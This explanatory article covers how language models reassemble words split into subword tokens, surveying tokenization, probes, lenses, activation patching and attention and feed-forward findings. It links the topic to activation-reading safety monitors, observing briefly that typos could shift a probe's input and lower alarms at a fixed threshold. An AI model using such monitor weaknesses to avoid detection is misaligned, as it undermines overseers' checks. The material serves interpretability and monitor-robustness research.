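# How language models rebuild word meaning from fragmented tokens, and what this means for monitors that read their activations

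## Why words reach the model in pieces, and how researchers look inside

A large language model is a program that predicts text one piece, or token, at a time. It takes a passage, assigns a probability to every possible next token, outputs one, appends it to the passage and runs again. The tokens come from a vocabulary that the developers fix before training. Common words usually have their own token, but the model receives rarer words, many names and most misspellings as several tokens. These fragments often have nothing to do with what the word means. Models still handle most such words well, so some process inside them must combine the fragments. Researchers call this process detokenization.

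Splitting words into fragments matters for safety because some monitors are small classifiers that read a model's activations instead of text. Activations are the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer, and the monitors check them for signs of something like a dangerous request. A typing error changes the fragments a word is split into. How much it also changes the monitor's input depends on how well and how early the model puts the word back together.

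### Cutting text into tokens

The most widely used way to build a vocabulary is byte-pair encoding, which Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, adapted from a 1994 data-compression algorithm. In 2015, translation systems had a list of 30,000 to 50,000 words and could not represent a word outside it. Using single letters would have covered every word but made sequences very long.

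Byte-pair encoding starts by splitting every word in a body of text into characters and adding an end-of-word marker. It counts all adjacent pairs of symbols, merges the most frequent pair into one new symbol wherever it occurs, and then repeats the process. The final vocabulary contains the original characters plus one new symbol for each merge, and the designer chooses the number of merges. To split a new word, the software breaks it into characters and applies the same merges in the same order.

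Sennrich and colleagues give a toy example with a dictionary of four words: low, lowest, newer and wider. The algorithm learns to join r to the end-of-word marker, l to o, lo to w, and finally e to the r that ends a word. "Lower" is not in the dictionary, but these merges turn it into two symbols, low and er.

If the last two letters are swapped to make "lowre", the merges still build "low", but the others need an "r" at the end of the word. This leaves "low", "r", "e" and a bare end marker, four symbols where the correct spelling had two. The model receives only token numbers, and the number for "er" bears no relation to the numbers for "e" and "r", so nothing in the input shows that both strings contain the same five letters. The same happens with full-sized vocabularies. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) flip, delete or insert characters in words that have their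 own token. The tokenizer nearly always splits the corrupted words, since they are rarely in the vocabulary.

Sennrich and colleagues had reason to hope for meaningful fragments, because 56 of 100 rare words in their German data were compounds, which a translator can often work out part by part. But the algorithm uses only frequencies, so it can split words oddly. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives examples from Llama 2, a family of open models from Meta. Its tokenizer splits "patrolling" into pat and rolling, and "northeastern" into n, ort, he and astern, with neither "north" nor "east" among the pieces. Even capitalization can change the split. "Hawaii" becomes two tokens with a capital letter (Hawai, i) and four without it (ha, w, ai, i).

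Splits also differ between models. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,000, so the same word can be a single token in one model and several in the other.

### One word's path through the model

The version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters splits "northeastern" into four tokens, one of which is "he". Like nearly all current language models, it is a transformer, a stack of blocks with the same design. The model first looks up each token's embedding, a vector of 4,096 numbers, in a table. At this stage, the vector for "he" is the same whether the token comes from "northeastern" or from anywhere else.

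The four vectors then pass through 32 blocks, also called layers. Each position in the text has its own running sum, the residual stream, and every block adds to it twice. If x is the vector at one position when it enters a block, then, leaving out a rescaling step before each addition:

m = x + Attention(x, and the vectors at earlier positions)

x′ = m + FeedForward(m)

The vector x′ is the hidden state, or activation, at that position after that layer, and it is the input to the next block.

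Only attention moves information between positions. Each layer has many attention heads working in parallel. A head computes a query, a key and a value vector from each position. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at the positions available to it, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and uses those weights to mix the values. It then multiplies the mixture by another matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. The feed-forward layer transforms the vector at each position separately, so it can compose n, ort, he and astern into a word only after attention has brought information about them to one position.

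After the last block, a matrix called the unembedding converts the final vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a teaching tool for people outside the field, points out that the model makes this prediction at every position in the input, not just at the end, although chat interfaces hide this. The vector above "he" therefore carries information about the word so far and also has to become a prediction of what follows.

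### Why the whole word forms at its last token

In models of this type, each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. At "he", the model has only the letters "northe", which could also begin "northern". All four pieces first become available at "astern" and remain available to later positions. Similarly, only the final position in a prompt has access to the full input. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) uses this to choose where to look for computations that depend on the whole prompt.

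A model can still predict the rest of a word or phrase from its first tokens. Feucht and colleagues note that "Space" alone might lead to the Space Needle, a space station or the film Space Jam, whereas "The", "E" and "iff" may be enough to suggest the Eiffel Tower. The prediction depends on context and on how common the name is. It cannot use letters in later tokens, so most work on detokenization examines the hidden state at the last position of the word.

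The term goes back to Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*. These researchers at the AI company Anthropic had altered the feed-forward layers of their models to make single neurons easier to interpret. In models of 16 to 64 layers they found early neurons that respond to the last token of a split word, such as the "ing" in "Trend" plus "ing", and they described the early layers as mapping the artificial structure of tokens to something more natural and meaningful. They called this "de-tokenization". The evidence was a handful of examples from models with an unusual design, and Elhage and colleagues themselves described the overall picture as very preliminary. (Programmers use the same word for the software step that turns token numbers back into text, which is unrelated.)

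Later researchers wanted to measure detokenization, which requires a standard for what a correctly assembled word looks like. One solution is to split a word artificially. "Cats" has its own token in Llama 2, but an experimenter can feed it in as "ca" and "ts" and compare the result with the intact word. Busigin and Pinter (2026) rely entirely on this method in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*. Its drawback, which they acknowledge, is that words like "northeastern" have no single-token version to serve as the standard, and detokenization probably matters most for rare words, technical terms and proper names.

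### Comparing two hidden states

The usual measure of how alike two vectors are is cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The numerator multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator divides this sum by the vectors' lengths, so only their directions affect the result. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

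Busigin and Pinter use it to define canonicity. They run a word through the model once as a single token and once artificially split into several, take the hidden state at the word's last position near the end of the model (layer 30 of 32 in Llama 2 7B), and compute the cosine similarity of the two states. In their pairs of words that share a token, a badly assembled split still has a similarity of about 0.43 to the hidden state of the *other* word, so a score near 0.43 does not mean that a word is half assembled. A low score also does not prove that the meaning is lost. Busigin and Pinter leave open the possibility that the model might hold it in another form that later layers can use.

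### Instruments that read

Lincroft and colleagues divide the tools into two groups, those that read the model's internal state without changing it and those that change it and record the effect on the output. Probes and the logit lens are in the first group.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on hidden states to predict some property. Feucht and colleagues trained probes to predict nearby tokens from the hidden state at one position. They used a separate probe for each layer and each target, which was the token at that position, one of the three before it, or the next one. To classify whether a string of tokens is a real word, Kaplan and colleagues gave each hidden state the most common label among its four nearest training examples. Busigin and Pinter used a simpler method. They averaged the hidden states of successful and failed splits separately, then measured how far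 a new state lay along the line from one average to the other.

Researchers must choose a probe's categories in advance, a drawback that *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) stresses. If a probe can recover a token from a vector, the information is there, but the model may never use it. A different kind of classifier might also have succeeded where a probe fails.

Papers often report a probe's performance as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive case higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose two successful splits score 0.9 and 0.4, and two failed ones score 0.6 and 0.1. The successful split scores higher in three of the four possible pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. Busigin and Pinter checked their probe by shuffling the labels, and its AUROC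 fell to between 0.49 and 0.52, as expected.

The AUROC depends on which cases are compared, which matters for monitors. Busigin and Pinter kept only the top and bottom fifths of their words by canonicity, and leaving out the middle makes the task easier. The AUROC also doesn't show the effect of using a fixed threshold. If a typing error lowered every score by the same amount, the AUROC would not change, but a monitor that raises an alarm above a fixed score would raise fewer alarms.

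The logit lens needs no training. The blog post *interpreting GPT* (nostalgebraist, 2020) took hidden states from the middle of OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and applied the unembedding to them as if they came from the last block. This produces a ranking of tokens at every layer, which shows roughly how a prediction develops. The post warns that the lens reveals only part of what is going on. Early layers often yield nonsense. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Furman and colleagues, 2023) found the method unreliable on some models, including BLOOM and GPT-Neo, partly because the same feature can take a different form at different depths. The paper's tuned lens learns a correction for each layer. A newer variant, listed in *MicroLens* (2026) as the J-lens, instead uses web text to estimate how a small change at a given layer affects the final layer on average.

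All of these lenses were built to identify the *next* token. To identify the *current* word, Kaplan and colleagues instead compare the hidden state with the table of input embeddings. This works for "cats", which has an entry in the table, but cannot work for "northeastern", which has none.

### Instruments that intervene

Patchscopes avoids this limit by having the model put its own hidden state into words. Researchers take a vector from one run and use it to replace one token's vector in a second run on a different prompt. Kaplan and colleagues use a prompt that asks the model to repeat a word twice, with the last token's hidden state standing in for the word. If the model then writes all four tokens of "northeastern", the vector contained enough information to identify the word.

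A success shows only that the vector held enough information for the later layers to produce the word. Those layers still process the vector, and Ghandeharioun and colleagues caution that they can add information it did not hold. The method does rule out help from the original text, because the second prompt does not contain it. A failure is harder to interpret, because the word may be missing from the vector, or the model may be unable to use a vector from that layer at that position.

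Activation patching also inserts a vector, but researchers use it to find causes. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A third run repeats the Colosseum prompt with one activation copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes to "Paris", that activation was sufficient to produce the change in this context.

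Busigin and Pinter apply the method to word fragments. Their pairs consist of one split that the model assembles well and one that it assembles badly, with one token in common, for instance "po" plus "or" and "err" plus "or". They copy the output of a single component from the good run into the bad one and check whether the final hidden state moves towards "poor". The score is the share of the gap that the patch closes:

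gap closed = (patched similarity − failed baseline) / (successful baseline − failed baseline)

The baselines in Llama 2 7B are about 0.43 and 0.95, so a patch that raised the similarity to 0.69 would close half the gap. Because the two words share a token, any difference must come from the token they do not share. This makes the result much easier to interpret than a comparison of unrelated words.

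Activation patching has several other names, including causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) list these names in *How to use and interpret activation patching* and warn that applying the method and interpreting its results both involve many subtleties. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) found that the choice of metric and the method of corrupting the input can change which components appear to matter. They also report tentative evidence that some corruptions push a model outside its normal range of behavior, where its responses may reveal little about how it handles ordinary text.

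Ablation removes a component's contribution, usually by setting its output to zero, and measures how much worse the model performs. It tests whether the component is necessary, while patching an activation from a successful run into a failed one tests whether it is sufficient. The two tests can disagree. Ablation can make a component look unnecessary because another component compensates for its loss. It can also make a component look essential because the model was never trained with that output at zero, so the change disrupts later computation. To guard against the second error, Kaplan and colleagues remove the feed-forward outputs that seem to carry a word in one run and an equal number of randomly chosen outputs in another.

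### Layer numbers differ from paper to paper

Busigin and Pinter count layers from zero, so the "Layer 1" prominent in their results is the model's second block. Ghandeharioun and colleagues count from one and would call that block layer 2. For Llama 2 7B, Feucht and colleagues number the embeddings −1, the blocks 0 to 31 and the final output 32. Kaplan and colleagues place the early peak of attention between a word's fragments at layers 1–2 in their introduction, but at layers 2–3 in the section with the measurements. A one-layer difference between papers, or even within one, may therefore reflect only how the layers were counted.

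## How attention carries the earlier pieces to the end of the word

At the last position of "northeastern", Llama 2 starts with only the embedding of "astern". Information about the earlier tokens, "n", "ort" and "he", can reach that position only through attention.

### Where the last token attends

Attention weights are the simplest evidence, because anyone running the model can record them. Kaplan and colleagues took 1,000 documents from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and found 5,571 words that the Llama 2 7B tokenizer splits into two tokens. They ran these words through the model in their original context and averaged the attention weight from the second token to the first at each layer. The average peaks in the second and third layers, then drops by up to about 90%.

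Part of this peak is unrelated to split words, because early layers attend to nearby tokens in general. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) measured how much attention goes to the previous five tokens in several families of small models, including GPT-2 and Pythia, and found the largest share in the early layers. As a control, Kaplan and colleagues therefore measured how much attention a single-token word gives to the token before it. That curve has a similar shape but a much lower early peak.

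Their appendix compares the two groups at every layer. Its rows run from 0 to 31, so "layer 1" there is the model's second block. Split words give more weight to the preceding token than single-token words do in layers 1 and 2, but less in layer 0 and in layers 3 to 17. This suggests that the last position quickly collects information from the earlier fragment and then mostly stops attending to it. After layer 17, the group that gives more weight to the preceding token changes several times. These changes may not mean much, because with thousands of words even a very small difference passes a significance test, and Kaplan and colleagues suggest that attention matters less at that depth. Words of three and four tokens show the same early peak and later decline.

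A high attention weight does not guarantee that much information moves. The output of a head at position i is

output_i = Σ_j α_ij f(x_j)

where α_ij is the weight on position j and f(x_j) is the vector that the head computes from the hidden state there. If that vector is short, a large weight adds little. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, avoid the problem by comparing the contributions themselves. When a vector y is a sum of several parts z, they score each part by

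proximity(z, y) = max(|y| − |z − y|, 0)

and divide by the total over all parts. Here the length |y| is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. Suppose y = (3, 1) is the sum of (3, 0) and (0, 1). The length of y is 4, the first part lies at a distance of 1 and the second at a distance of 3, so their proximities are 3 and 1 and they receive 75% and 25% of the credit.

Ferrando and Voita applied this measure to Llama 2 7B on 1,000 sentences of web text and found several previous-token heads, which draw more than half of their influence from the token just before at least 70% of the time. Nearly all of them are by far the most important heads in their layers. The lower layers also contain other heads, called "subword merging heads", that bring information from earlier fragments of a word to later ones. These rank among the most important heads in their layers when the current token continues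 a word, and contribute little otherwise.

### How a head finds the right partner

Some heads respond to whether two tokens belong together. Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues explain part of how this works in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025), which studies the smallest version of GPT-2, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads each. They worked mainly from the weights of the first layer, without running text through the model.

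GPT-2 has a learned vector for each of its 1,024 positions and adds it to the token's embedding. This scheme is called learned absolute position encoding. If e_i is the embedding of the token at position i and p_i is the position vector, the first block receives e_i + p_i. Before computing attention, the model normalizes this sum. It subtracts the average of the entries, divides by their standard deviation σ_i, and then rescales and shifts the result with learned numbers. Everything except the division can be folded into the matrices that produce queries and keys. So let

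x_i = (e_i + p_i) / σ_i

and let W_Q, W_K, b_Q and b_K be the folded matrices and constant vectors of one head. Its score for attending from position i to position j is the product of a query and a key:

s_ij = (x_i W_Q + b_Q)(x_j W_K + b_K)ᵀ

Multiplying this out gives four products. The two that contain b_K do not depend on j, so they add the same amount to the score of every candidate position. Softmax exponentiates the scores and divides by their sum, and a shared constant cancels in that division. With A = W_Q W_Kᵀ and b = b_Q W_Kᵀ, this leaves

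s_ij = x_i A x_jᵀ + b x_jᵀ

The first term compares the two positions, while the second depends only on the earlier one. Writing each x in terms of its token and position parts produces six terms:

s_ij = (e_i A e_jᵀ + p_i A p_jᵀ + p_i A e_jᵀ + e_i A p_jᵀ) / (σ_i σ_j) + (b e_jᵀ + b p_jᵀ) / σ_j

The term e_i A e_jᵀ measures how strongly one token matches another, regardless of their positions. Kamoda and colleagues fixed the current token and computed this term for all 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. When the current token is "tarian", the best match in head 4 is "Liber". For "iens", head 7 ranks "sap" first and "Al" second, which would complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". Head 7 also pairs whole words, such as "Jackson" with "Michael", "Peter" and "Jesse", and "chloride" with "aluminum" and "copper".

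Kamoda and colleagues counted pairs of adjacent tokens in a large collection of web text and tested whether the term scores frequent predecessors of a token above rare ones. The AUROC, averaged over all current tokens, is 0.88 for head 7, 0.81 for head 11 and 0.79 for head 6. Head 4, which found "Liber", averages only 0.69. Four of the twelve heads fall below 0.5. One of them, head 1, matches a token most strongly with another copy of itself, and pairing "iens" with "iens" does not help to build "sapiens". The AUROC counts every frequent pair, including two complete words that tend to occur together, so it does not measure word assembly alone.

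A matching token is no use if it is 300 tokens back in a different sentence. The position terms reduce this problem by favoring nearby tokens. The value of b p_jᵀ / σ_j rises almost steadily with j, and position i cannot attend to later positions, so this term is highest for the positions closest to i. The other purely positional term, p_i A p_jᵀ, oscillates but also favors close positions. After softmax, the sum of the two terms puts nearly all the weight on the last few positions, and the oscillation almost disappears. A "Liber" directly before "tarian" therefore scores well on both match and position.

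Kamoda and colleagues checked this against real text by measuring attention from position 500. Head 7 follows the pattern that the position terms predict, but head 1 doesn't, because its token-to-token scores range from about −50 to 100 and outweigh its position scores, which stay between about −40 and 0. They also removed each of the six terms in turn to see how much the attention weights changed. The two mixed terms, p_i A e_jᵀ and e_i A p_jᵀ, matter less than the others. The term b e_jᵀ matters more than they had expected detokenization to require. In head 7 it correlates with token frequency at −0.68, so rare tokens attract more attention than common ones whatever the current token is.

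The analysis covers only one layer of a small model from 2019. Newer models such as Llama 3 and Gemma 2 have no constant vector b in their queries, so two of the six terms vanish, and they also encode position differently. Kamoda and colleagues note that a single-token word has no fragments to collect, so something should weaken its attention to neighboring tokens, but they have not found this mechanism in the weights. The lower peak for single-token words in Llama 2 suggests that some such mechanism exists.

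### Moving one attention output between runs

The attention scores in GPT-2 show which tokens a head attends to, but not whether the model depends on the information the head retrieves. To test that, Busigin and Pinter used activation patching on Llama 2 7B and measured success by canonicity. They drew pairs of two-token splits, one well assembled and one badly assembled, from a pool of 8,933 single-token words. The two splits in each pair differed in canonicity by at least 0.30.

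In 6,409 pairs, the two words share their last token. "Poor", split into "po" and "or", reaches a canonicity of 0.91, while "error", split into "err" and "or", reaches 0.48. The last position starts from the same embedding, "or", in both runs, so any later difference must come from the first token through attention. In another 6,254 pairs, the words share their first token, as in "fo" plus "lder" (0.94) and "fo" plus "od" (0.51). These pairs isolate the effect of the feed-forward layers.

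They measured canonicity in layer 30 of 32 because the similarity of hidden states tracks the model's next-token predictions best there. The rank correlation between this similarity and the divergence between predictions for the split and intact word is −0.86. The relationship breaks down in the final layer as the model reshapes the vector into a prediction.

In the main experiment, Busigin and Pinter copied the output of the attention block in Layer 1 at the last position from the "po" plus "or" run into the "err" plus "or" run. They then compared the hidden state in layer 30 with that of the intact word "poor". Across all pairs that share their last token, the patch closes 53% of the gap between the baselines of 0.43 and 0.95:

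0.43 + 0.53 × (0.95 − 0.43) ≈ 0.71

Replacing a single vector, at one position in one layer, closes more than half the gap between the wrong word and the right one. A vector taken from the same place in an unrelated word closes only 8% of it. The patch also raises how often the model's top choice for the next token matches its choice after the intact source word, from 3.5% of runs to 27.6%. On the successful split, the two match in 60.4% of runs.

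Patching any component in Layer 0 has no effect, and patching attention in later layers adds little. This agrees with the attention weights, where split words stand out in Layers 1 and 2 but not in Layer 0. Patching the whole residual stream at the last position after Layer 1 closes 60.5% of the gap, only a little more than patching the attention output alone, so most of what the last position has received about the first token by then seems to have come through Layer 1's attention block.

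Attention in layer 1 also carries information between ordinary words, so the patch might have a similar effect on any two tokens. Busigin and Pinter tested this with 1,000 sequences of two single-token words, paired so that the second word matched, such as "the cat" and "a cat". Because these sequences have no single-token version to compare against, they measured both ordinary pairs and split words against the source run's hidden state in layer 30. On this measure, the patch closes 6.2% of the gap for ordinary pairs and 50.8% for split words, about eight times as much.

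The control averages over 1,000 ordinary sequences, so it would not reveal whether names and set expressions behave more like split words or like ordinary word pairs such as "the cat". They may behave more like split words, because in GPT-2 the same head that links "sap" to "iens" also links "Peter" to "Jackson".

Patching shows that the attention output is sufficient to move the result in this setting. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) provide evidence that the model needs attention within a word in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*. They fed questions to three newer models one character at a time. They blocked attention among the characters that would normally form one token by setting the scores for those connections to minus infinity, which gives them a weight of zero after softmax. They left attention to characters outside the group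 intact.

At every layer, they compared each hidden state with the table of input embeddings and listed the five best matches. The recovery score is the share of the text's normal tokens that appear anywhere in these lists. Without blocking, it peaks at about 96% in Gemma 2 9B, between 51% and 55% in Qwen 2.5 7B, and between 56% and 71% in Llama 3.2 3B, depending on the set of questions. Blocking attention within the groups in the first five layers lowered the score in all three models and on all four sets of questions. A separate test blocked these connections from a chosen layer to the end. Accuracy on the questions fell sharply when the blocking began early and much less when it began late.

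The intervention is less targeted than a patch. As Yang and colleagues write the formula, it also stops each character from attending to itself, which might account for some of the damage. They do not identify the heads responsible. Still, the result extends the case for early attention to models from 2024 and to words split much more finely than into two tokens.

### What the heads pass on

Each layer of Llama 2 7B has 32 attention heads. Busigin and Pinter patched the heads' outputs separately and found that three heads produce most of the effect in Layer 1. Patching head 27 alone closes 17% of the gap, and patching heads 24 and 28 together closes 7%. Patching all three closes 39%, well above the sum of 24%, so their effects reinforce each other. The other 29 heads account for the rest of the 53% in small amounts.

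They also patched the components of each head. Replacing the value vectors at the first token, which supply the content that a head mixes, reproduces almost the whole effect. Replacing the queries, keys or resulting attention weights changes almost nothing. The heads therefore give about as much weight to the first token in a failed split as in a successful one, but the content they take from it differs.

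This finding is limited because the input sequences contain only a start-of-text marker and the word itself. When the model reaches "or", the only earlier positions are that marker and the first fragment, so a head can hardly pick the wrong one. In running text it has hundreds of candidates, and the matching of tokens and positions that Kamoda and colleagues describe matters much more. The value vectors explain why two splits in this experiment come out differently, but not how a head picks out "err" in the middle of a long paragraph.

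Busigin and Pinter found that the outputs of the three heads point only slightly towards the embedding of the intact word. Their average cosine similarity with it is 0.053, against −0.01 for the other heads. A cosine of 0.053 means that about 0.3% of a vector's squared length lies along the given direction. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.016 of zero, so 0.053 is small but more than chance would usually produce. How far the heads' combined output points towards the intact word also has a rank correlation of 0.52 with the success of the split.

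Busigin and Pinter describe this as a small nudge toward the word. In pairs that share the first token, patching the same output closes only 1% of the gap, so the nudge depends on which token came first and is not a general signal that assembly has succeeded. The remaining 99.7% of the vector's squared length may well matter too, despite the low cosine with the word's input embedding, because later layers don't have to store the word in that direction.

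### Longer words pass information along in steps

Rare words often have more than two tokens. To study longer splits, Busigin and Pinter divided single-token words into as many as six pieces and paired words that differ only in the first piece, such as "ant-ic-ipa-tion" and "part-ic-ipa-tion". The information that distinguishes the two words then has to move from the first piece to the last.

This time they patched the whole residual stream at the last position, one layer at a time, and recorded the first layer where the patch closed 80% of the gap. By that layer, most of the information needed at the last position has arrived. Two-token words reach this threshold by Layer 2 and six-token words by Layer 6, which is only 19% of the way through the model. Going from two tokens to three adds about three layers, but each further token adds less than one.

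The timing depends on a token's distance from the end of the word as well as on the word's length. In 4,609 pairs of three-token words that differ only in the middle token, the patch reaches 80% by Layer 3. When the first token differs, which is one position further from the end, it takes until Layer 5.

The intermediate positions help pass information from the first token to the last position. Busigin and Pinter showed this by replacing the hidden state at an intermediate position in successful runs with the one from the failed run, then measuring how far canonicity fell at the last position. The intermediate token is the same in both words, so the two states can differ only in the information that position received from the first token. Any drop in canonicity must therefore come from losing that information.

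Each intermediate position matters for only two or three layers, and this window starts about one layer later with each token further into the word. The second position has its largest effect at Layer 2 in both three-token and five-token words, so its timing depends on its place in the word rather than the word's length.

Previous-token heads are a natural explanation, since a head that attends only to the token before it moves information one position per layer. If the model relied on these heads alone, each additional token should require another full layer. The measured number of extra layers per token is lower, so some information must skip positions. The subword merging heads that Ferrando and Voita found in the same model could carry this information, but nobody has tested whether they do.

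Busigin and Pinter found signs of parallel routes. Replacing all intermediate positions at once lowers canonicity by up to 9% in three-token words and 21% in five-token words. The combined drop is 1.4 times the sum of the drops from replacing each position separately in four-token words, and 1.6 times in five-token words. When only one position is replaced, the others partly make up for it. The percentages understate the damage, because even a completely wrong word keeps about 45% of the successful score in the two-token pairs.

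Some models also have more trouble rebuilding longer tokens from single characters. In Qwen 2.5 7B, Yang and colleagues recovered at most 86% of two-character tokens but only 39% of those with five or more characters. The corresponding figures were 89% and 72% in Llama 3.2 3B, and 83% and 82% in Gemma 2 9B. The number of pieces therefore does not set a fixed limit on assembly.

### Why some models need more layers

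Busigin and Pinter repeated the measurements on twelve models from eight families. In all twelve, attention brings in the earlier tokens and feed-forward layers combine them, but this happens at very different depths. The table shows the first layer at which a patch of the residual stream closes 80% of the gap, counting layers from zero.

| Model | Position encoding | Layers in model | 2 tokens | 3 tokens | 4 tokens |
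|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J 6B | rotary | 28 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Llama 2 7B | rotary | 32 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | rotary | 26 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Pythia 410M | rotary | 24 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Pythia 1B | rotary | 16 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | rotary | 32 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| BLOOM 7B1 | ALiBi | 30 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | learned absolute | 24 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| OPT 1.3B | learned absolute | 24 | 7 | 10 | 11 |
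| GPT-2 Large | learned absolute | 36 | 7 | 13 | 15 |
| GPT-2 XL | learned absolute | 48 | 7 | 14 | 17 |
| OPT 6.7B | learned absolute | 32 | 10 | 13 | 14 |

Busigin and Pinter summarize the ranges as 1 to 5 layers for models with rotary position encoding and 5 to 10 for models with learned absolute positions. In the table, two-token words in rotary models need no layers beyond Layer 3. The layer a monitor reads can therefore correspond to very different stages of assembly in different models. At Layer 4, a probe on Llama 2 7B would read two-token words that are largely complete, while a probe on OPT 6.7B would read them well before they reach that point.

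Rotary encoding, which Llama, Gemma and Pythia use, rotates the queries and keys and adds nothing to the embeddings. It divides each query or key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates the point by an angle proportional to the token's position. When the model takes the dot product of a query at position i and a key at position j, the rotations partly cancel, so position affects the result only through the distance between i and j. The pairs rotate at different speeds, from one radian per token down to about one ten-thousandth of a radian.

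Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, show how this lets a head single out the previous token. Suppose that all keys are the same and that the query is the same vector turned by one step, so that it lines up with the key one position back. For a pair that rotates by g radians per token, the score is then proportional to

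cos(g(i − j − 1))

At the fastest speed, g = 1, the previous token scores 1, while the current token and the one two places back each score cos(1), or about 0.54. If the vectors are long enough to multiply these scores by ten, softmax gives the previous token about 100 times the weight of either of the other two. At the slowest speed, all three scores would be nearly equal. But the fast rotation repeats, so the token seven places back scores 0.96, almost as high as the previous token. A reliable head therefore needs several speeds at once.

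Barbero and colleagues found a head of this kind in the first layer of Gemma 7B that relies mostly on the fastest rotations. They also proved that a head with no position encoding cannot learn the pattern. Another head in Gemma combines position with content. The tokenizer splits "I'm" into "I", an apostrophe and "m", and this head attends from "m" to the apostrophe. When no apostrophe comes directly before a token, the head attends to the marker at the start of the text.

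ALiBi, the position scheme in BLOOM, subtracts a penalty from each attention score in proportion to distance. This gives the model relative position directly, but the penalty is smallest for the current token, so distance alone cannot make a head attend most to the previous token. BLOOM needs five layers for two-token words, the same as the fastest model with learned positions, and 17 for four-token words, the same as the slowest.

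Busigin and Pinter propose that an attention head with access to relative position can pick out the previous token at Layer 1 and transfer its information in one step. A model with learned absolute positions would first have to compute from two separate position vectors that the tokens are adjacent, which might take several layers. They say they have not tested this explanation.

The comparison rules out some alternative explanations. GPT-J and GPT-Neo have the same tokenizer, training data and type of feed-forward layer. Yet patching the residual stream after Layer 1 closes 82.8% of the gap in GPT-J, which has rotary encoding, and only 4.0% in GPT-Neo, which has learned positions. GPT-J is more than four times larger, but size is unlikely to explain the difference, because OPT 6.7B is even larger and takes the longest on two-token words. With only twelve models, other differences between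 the families could still contribute.

The analysis of GPT-2 by Kamoda and colleagues also complicates the explanation. In the smallest GPT-2, learned position vectors already favor nearby tokens in the first layer, and some heads there match likely partners. But in GPT-2 Large and XL, patching after Layer 1 closes only 2.3% of the gap. A general preference for nearby tokens may be too diffuse to pick out one neighbor, or early heads may attend to the right token without passing on enough information for later layers to use. The smallest GPT-2 may also differ from the larger models. The short test sequences are a further problem for the explanation, because a head choosing among a start marker and a few fragments should not need very precise position information. If position encoding is the cause, it probably acts through attention patterns that the heads learned during training on long texts.

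A direct test would be to train otherwise identical models with different position encodings and compare the layers at which they assemble words. Barbero and colleagues trained versions of Gemma 2B from scratch with full rotary encoding, with some of the rotations removed, and with no position encoding, but they compared only how well the models predicted text.

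## How feed-forward layers compose the pieces into a word

Attention adds information about a word's earlier tokens to the vector at its last token. When Llama 2 reads "poor" as "po" and "or", the vector at "or" comes to contain the embedding of "or" plus some information about "po". But "or" contributes the same embedding to "error". Representing "poor" as a word requires something in the vector that appears only when "po" and "or" occur together. Adding separate contributions can't produce that, but the feed-forward layer can, because it applies a nonlinear function to the sum.

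### Keys, values and the idea of a stored lexicon

A feed-forward layer multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. The entries in the middle are the layer's neurons. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, wrote the output as a sum over these neurons:

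FF(x) = Σ_i f(x · k_i) v_i

Neuron i has a vector k_i in the first matrix, called its key, and a vector v_i in the second, called its value. The dot product x · k_i measures how well the input matches the key. The function f turns this match into a coefficient; ReLU, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero. The layer then adds up the values, each weighted by its coefficient. This description follows from the algebra and holds for any layer of this design. Geva and colleagues claim further that trained layers work as memories, in which the keys match patterns in the text and the values hold what the layer adds when a pattern occurs.

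A neuron of this kind can recognize a pair of tokens. Suppose that the dot product with its key rises by 1 if the previous token was "po" and by another 1 if the current token is "or", and that the layer adds a constant of −1.5 before applying ReLU. The coefficient is then 0.5 for "poor" and 0 if either piece is missing. Llama 2 has no such constants. Its neurons compute two dot products, pass one of them through SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, and multiply the results:

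a_i = SiLU(x · g_i) (x · u_i)

If g_i matches "po" and u_i matches "or", the product is large only when both are present. Trained neurons may not separate the pieces this cleanly, but the example shows how a feed-forward layer can respond to a combination of pieces without responding to either one alone.

Geva and colleagues examined a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons in each layer. They sampled ten keys per layer and collected the 25 pieces of text that produced the largest coefficients for each key. Graduate students looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25. They found at least one pattern for every key and 3.6 on average. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were shallow, such as texts that end in the word "substitutes". In the upper layers, more patterns concerned a topic, such as television shows. Word assembly needs shallow patterns, since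 recognizing "northeastern" means responding to a particular short run of tokens.

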